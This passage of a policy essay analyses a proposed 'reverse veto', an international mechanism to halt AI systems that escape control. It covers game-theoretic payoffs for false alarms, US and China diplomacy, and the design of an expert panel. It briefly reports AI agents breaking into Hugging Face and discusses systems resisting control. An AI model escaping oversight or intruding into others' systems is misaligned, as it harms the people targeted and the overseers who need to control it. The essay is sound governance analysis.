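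Some of Chatham House's other proposals would help with the first one. It proposes emergency channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In the constructed example, American officials could use one at hour 2 to assure China and Russia that the agents are not an American cyberattack. Chatham House also wants developers to build in off switches, and it wants governments to have teams of experts who can travel at short notice. It suggests starting with teams from allied countries, which already trust each other enough to share intelligence. Allied inspectors would get into Texas easily, but China and Russia might not believe their report, so the council would still need a mixed team.

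The most useful of the proposals for a reverse veto comes from Chatham House, which wants national laws that give governments emergency powers automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, while courts and transparency rules guarded against abuse. Each of the five governments could pass such a law before any treaty was in force, and could make an accepted alarm from a technical office one of the conditions. American law would then require the company in Texas to stop the model at hour 6, and American officials who wanted to keep it running would have to lift the order.

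## Whether the United States and China would accept one for AI

Any of seven states could trigger the snapback, but its sanctions would fall only on Iran. A reverse veto on AI would apply mainly to the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. By accepting one, each country would give its main rival a way to stop its own most valuable AI systems.

### When a false alarm pays

Suppose the two governments agree that either can halt the other's training run for six weeks by filing an alarm, and that the halt stands unless both vote to lift it. Using invented scores, the state that files gains 3 from delaying its rival, and the rival loses 3. If the alarm is false, the filer loses 1 in reputation, so it still gains 3 − 1 = 2.

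Both governments can make this calculation. In the table, the American score comes first.

| | China files nothing | China files a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States files nothing** | 0 and 0 | −3 and 2 |
| **The United States files a false alarm** | 2 and −3 | −1 and −1 |

The United States scores 2 more if it files, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both file and end up at −1, worse than the 0 they would have had without an agreement. A government that expected this would refuse to sign.

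Suppose that filing an alarm also halts the filer's own comparable work, which lowers its score by 3. A false alarm then gives the filer 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, so it no longer gains from abuse. The accused state loses 3 from its own halt but gains 3 from the filer's, for a net score of 0.

A state still gains from filing an honest alarm under this reciprocal rule. Suppose it thinks the danger is real with probability q, and that a halt would then save it from harm worth H. The two delays cancel out, and the state loses reputation, valued at 1, only if it is wrong. Its expected gain from filing is therefore qH − (1 − q), which is positive when q is greater than 1/(1 + H). If H is 9, the state gains by filing whenever it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. Under the one-sided rule, it would gain by filing even if it knew there was no danger, so other governments could learn nothing from its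 alarms.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats the two states as equals. Reciprocity prevents abuse only if the filer loses at least 2 from its own halt. A state that is behind might lose less, because it could spend the six weeks studying its rival's published methods or installing chips. If it loses only 1, it gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 from a false alarm.

Small differences between the two states matter more as progress speeds up. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be accelerating development. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the exchange in which the prime minister read this out. If a six-week delay to the rival came to be worth 10 to the filer, and the filer lost 8 from its own delay,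 it would gain 1 from a false alarm even under the reciprocal rule.

Secret projects have a similar effect. A government that halts its companies but keeps a hidden military laboratory running might lose only half as much as it would from a full halt. It would then gain 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 from a false alarm. Reciprocity therefore depends on whether inspectors can find most of the large training runs in both countries.

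The example also covers only one round. Over many rounds, fear of retaliation could restrain both states. Under the one-sided rule, a state gains 2 by filing the first false alarm. If both states then file false alarms in every later round, each loses 1 per round. If each round matters δ times as much as the one before, those losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 when δ is 0.9 and 1 when δ is 0.5. They outweigh the initial gain when δ is above two thirds. A government that expects somebody to win the race within a year or two has little reason to care about later rounds.

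Finally, either state can act alone. The United States already slows Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, and it tightened those restrictions three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026. The new rules also cover chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States didn't need evidence of an emergency or anyone else's vote to do this, and American laboratories kept working. An agreement would have to offer it something that export controls do not, such as a way to stop a dangerous system already running in China.

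### What the two governments have said

At the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, the American representative said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also called "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation that endangered progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. China's vice-minister for foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu, urged governments to reach a consensus on AI governance. No speaker in the UN's summary proposed an international power to halt a training run.

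General Assembly votes on military AI are weak evidence of whether either government would accept such a power. In December 2024 the United States and China both supported a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which committed them to very little. It passed 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later the United States and Russia both opposed a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems.

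In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. That same week Xi visited the White House and called for AI to stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The visit led to a dialogue between the two governments on the risks and benefits of AI, and they "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the almost identical official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree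 to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In a reverse veto, those details would define the trigger and the standard for meeting it. Either government could use the channel to raise an alarm, but the announced terms do not require the other to do anything in response.

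Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had also agreed that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes and AI should not launch major military action by itself. A week later neither side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

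Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These positions are compatible because keeping officers in charge of weapons does not slow a country's AI companies, but an interim halt would slow them.

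China has been friendlier to international rules, but some of its demands would be hard to combine with a fast halt. At another Security Council debate on 24 November, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and for AI to remain under human control, according to People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) and Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He also objected to countries using a technological advantage to interfere in others' internal affairs, and warned against stretching the idea of national security to justify technological barriers. He said that the more urgent a situation became, the more time governments should leave for diplomacy. He was talking about armed conflict, but a Chinese official could easily make the same objection to a six-hour deadline.

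### What other governments have proposed

The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that France launched on 9 November 2026. The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised to have shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

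President Emmanuel Macron told a summit in Barbados on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica (2026). He suggested making access to markets depend on accepting the document's principles. That would put some pressure on companies whose governments had not signed, and no other government could veto it.

António Guterres called at the same summit for a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. In September he had warned that voluntary pauses would not work if they were isolated and nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An international halt with inspectors would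 answer that objection, but his proposed framework did not include one. He was also due to leave office at the end of December.

The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, came closest to asking for a power to stop something. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. A small state could get this through a contract, without a vote by Washington or Beijing, but the model would keep running outside Barbados.

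A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check developers' work, and the public can be confident that AI is used for good. The first principle could support a power to halt a system, but the announcement does not specify who would step in, or whether they could do so if the developer's government objected.

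| Commitment or proposal | Who has agreed | Power to stop an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 governments, including the United States and China | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | The United States and China, according to Bessent | None, though AI could not start major military action alone |
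| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders by 23 November, and several companies | Companies promise shutdown mechanisms but give no outside body control of them |
| Guterres's framework, November 2026 | Nobody yet | None announced |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Nobody yet | People should be able to "step in", but it is not settled who |

### Why they might never accept

A government that expects to win the AI race would dislike either version of the rule. The one-sided version would give its rival a reason to file false alarms, and the reciprocal version would stop its own work. If Bessent is right that the American lead is the best defence against Chinese models, a reciprocal halt would weaken that defence just when something had gone wrong. China could object that a reciprocal halt would keep it in second place while the United States continued to restrict its access to chips.

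Neither state could rely on a halt without checking that the other had obeyed it, so each would have to let the other's experts into its most sensitive data centres. As with the Baruch Plan, inspections thorough enough to reassure one side might look like spying to the other. A government that could not check would have to assume that its rival was still training in secret, which would give it a reason to do the same.

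Domestic politics make American acceptance harder. An American president needs two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, even though its rule for inspections is much weaker than a reverse veto. A president could sign an agreement without the Senate, but a successor could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

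This argument is convincing against a general power to halt AI training. It is hard to name an agreement in which the two leading powers let each other stop work that both considered vital to their security, and neither the United States nor China has hinted that it wants such an agreement.

### What might change their minds

The United States and China have already accepted reverse vetoes that apply to them. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections of their factories, and to the World Trade Organization, which applies negative consensus to rulings against them, although the United States has since found ways around such rulings. So neither government objects to every reverse veto on principle. But an inspection lasts a few days and a trade ruling concerns money, whereas a long halt to AI training might decide which country leads in AI.

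A narrow scope would reduce that worry. Xi, Fu, Bessent and Burnham have all called for people to stay in control of AI, at least for some of its uses. An agreement could therefore cover only systems that are acting outside their developers' control, and exclude misuse, trade disputes and ordinary military programmes. A halt could also apply only to that system, rather than to all AI training in the country. Excluding military programmes would leave a large gap, since a military system could escape control too, but neither government is likely to let its rival inspect its weapons.

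A narrower halt would complicate reciprocity, because the filer has to stop something of similar value. If China filed an alarm about an American model that served millions of customers, it might have to suspend a Chinese model of similar size. That would be a real sacrifice for China, but its customers would lose a service that nobody had raised an alarm about. Pausing one large training run instead would be easier to justify, although the negotiators would need to agree beforehand which run counted as equivalent.

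An expiry date also makes abuse less attractive. In the example, a six-week delay was worth 3. If the value of a delay rises in proportion to its length, a two-week delay is worth 1, just enough to offset the damage to the filer's reputation. A one-week delay is worth 0.5, so a false alarm would lose 0.5 even if the filer's own work continued. The agreement would have to limit repeated alarms, or a state could turn a one-week halt into a six-week one by filing six times. It would also need an exception for systems that inspectors had found resisting control.

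A serious incident might make governments accept terms they would refuse today. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The United States and China announced their incident channel in September, after weeks of growing demands for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews. The break-in probably helped bring about the agreement, though the summit was also a natural occasion for an announcement, and the two governments agreed only to talk.

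A worse incident could make the two countries more willing to agree, or less. If an American system damaged Chinese hospitals, Beijing might conclude it needed a right to have such systems stopped. Or it might suspect a deliberate attack and decide it needed to win the AI race. An agreement would be most likely after an incident that harmed both countries and came from a system that clearly nobody was directing. Even then, governments would need a draft ready, as Chatham House has argued.

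### Two states or the Security Council

In its statement of September 2025, the United States rejected control by international bodies. The incident channel a year later was consistent with that position because it involves no international body. This suggests that Washington would accept an agreement with Beijing more readily than a Security Council procedure, even if both gave China the same powers.

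States with little advanced AI would also have an incentive to misuse a reverse veto, because having to halt its own work deters a state only if that work is advanced. Guterres has said that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. Any permanent member of the Security Council could keep a halt in force by vetoing the resolution to lift it. A member with few advanced systems could file a false alarm against an American company, gain 3, lose 1 in reputation and lose almost nothing from its own halt. It could also offer to withdraw the alarm in exchange for something unrelated to AI.

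The unresolved dispute over whether the Iran sanctions returned makes a Council procedure even less attractive. The United States and China would each have to expect a similar dispute if they used such a procedure against one of the other's companies. The Council has only begun to organise itself on AI. An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to allAfrica.

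A two-state agreement has a different weakness, in that it can't set an intermediate threshold for stopping a halt. If one vote is enough to stop a halt, the accused state can protect itself, and the rule is an ordinary veto. If both votes are needed, the accuser can impose a halt alone. A body of five can require four votes, so that neither the accused nor the accuser can decide the outcome alone.

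Somebody else would therefore have to check the alarm. Each government could appoint two experts, and the two governments could jointly choose a fifth from a third country. The halt would begin when either government filed an alarm, and would end early if three of the five experts found no credible sign that the developer had lost control. Neither government's experts could end a halt or prolong it without at least one more vote. The two governments would have to choose the fifth expert and a substitute before any alarm. Otherwise, either could disable the panel by refusing to agree on a name.

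The agreement would not bind other countries, where companies could rent out data centres or run downloaded copies of a model. The United States and China could ask the Security Council to endorse it, much as the Council endorsed the Iran nuclear agreement in 2015, and to require all UN members to carry out its halts. The resolution would need to let the two governments and their experts decide when to end each halt, because otherwise Russia, France or the United Kingdom could prolong a halt by vetoing its end.

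The incident channel is the easiest place to start. The two governments could first agree on which incidents they must report and how soon the other side must answer. They could then agree that if one side raised an alarm about loss of control and the other didn't answer, the named system and a comparable one in the accuser's country would both be paused for a week. A government could avoid the pause simply by replying with evidence that people were in charge, so this would be a weak reverse veto, but it would penalise silence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed international standards before then.
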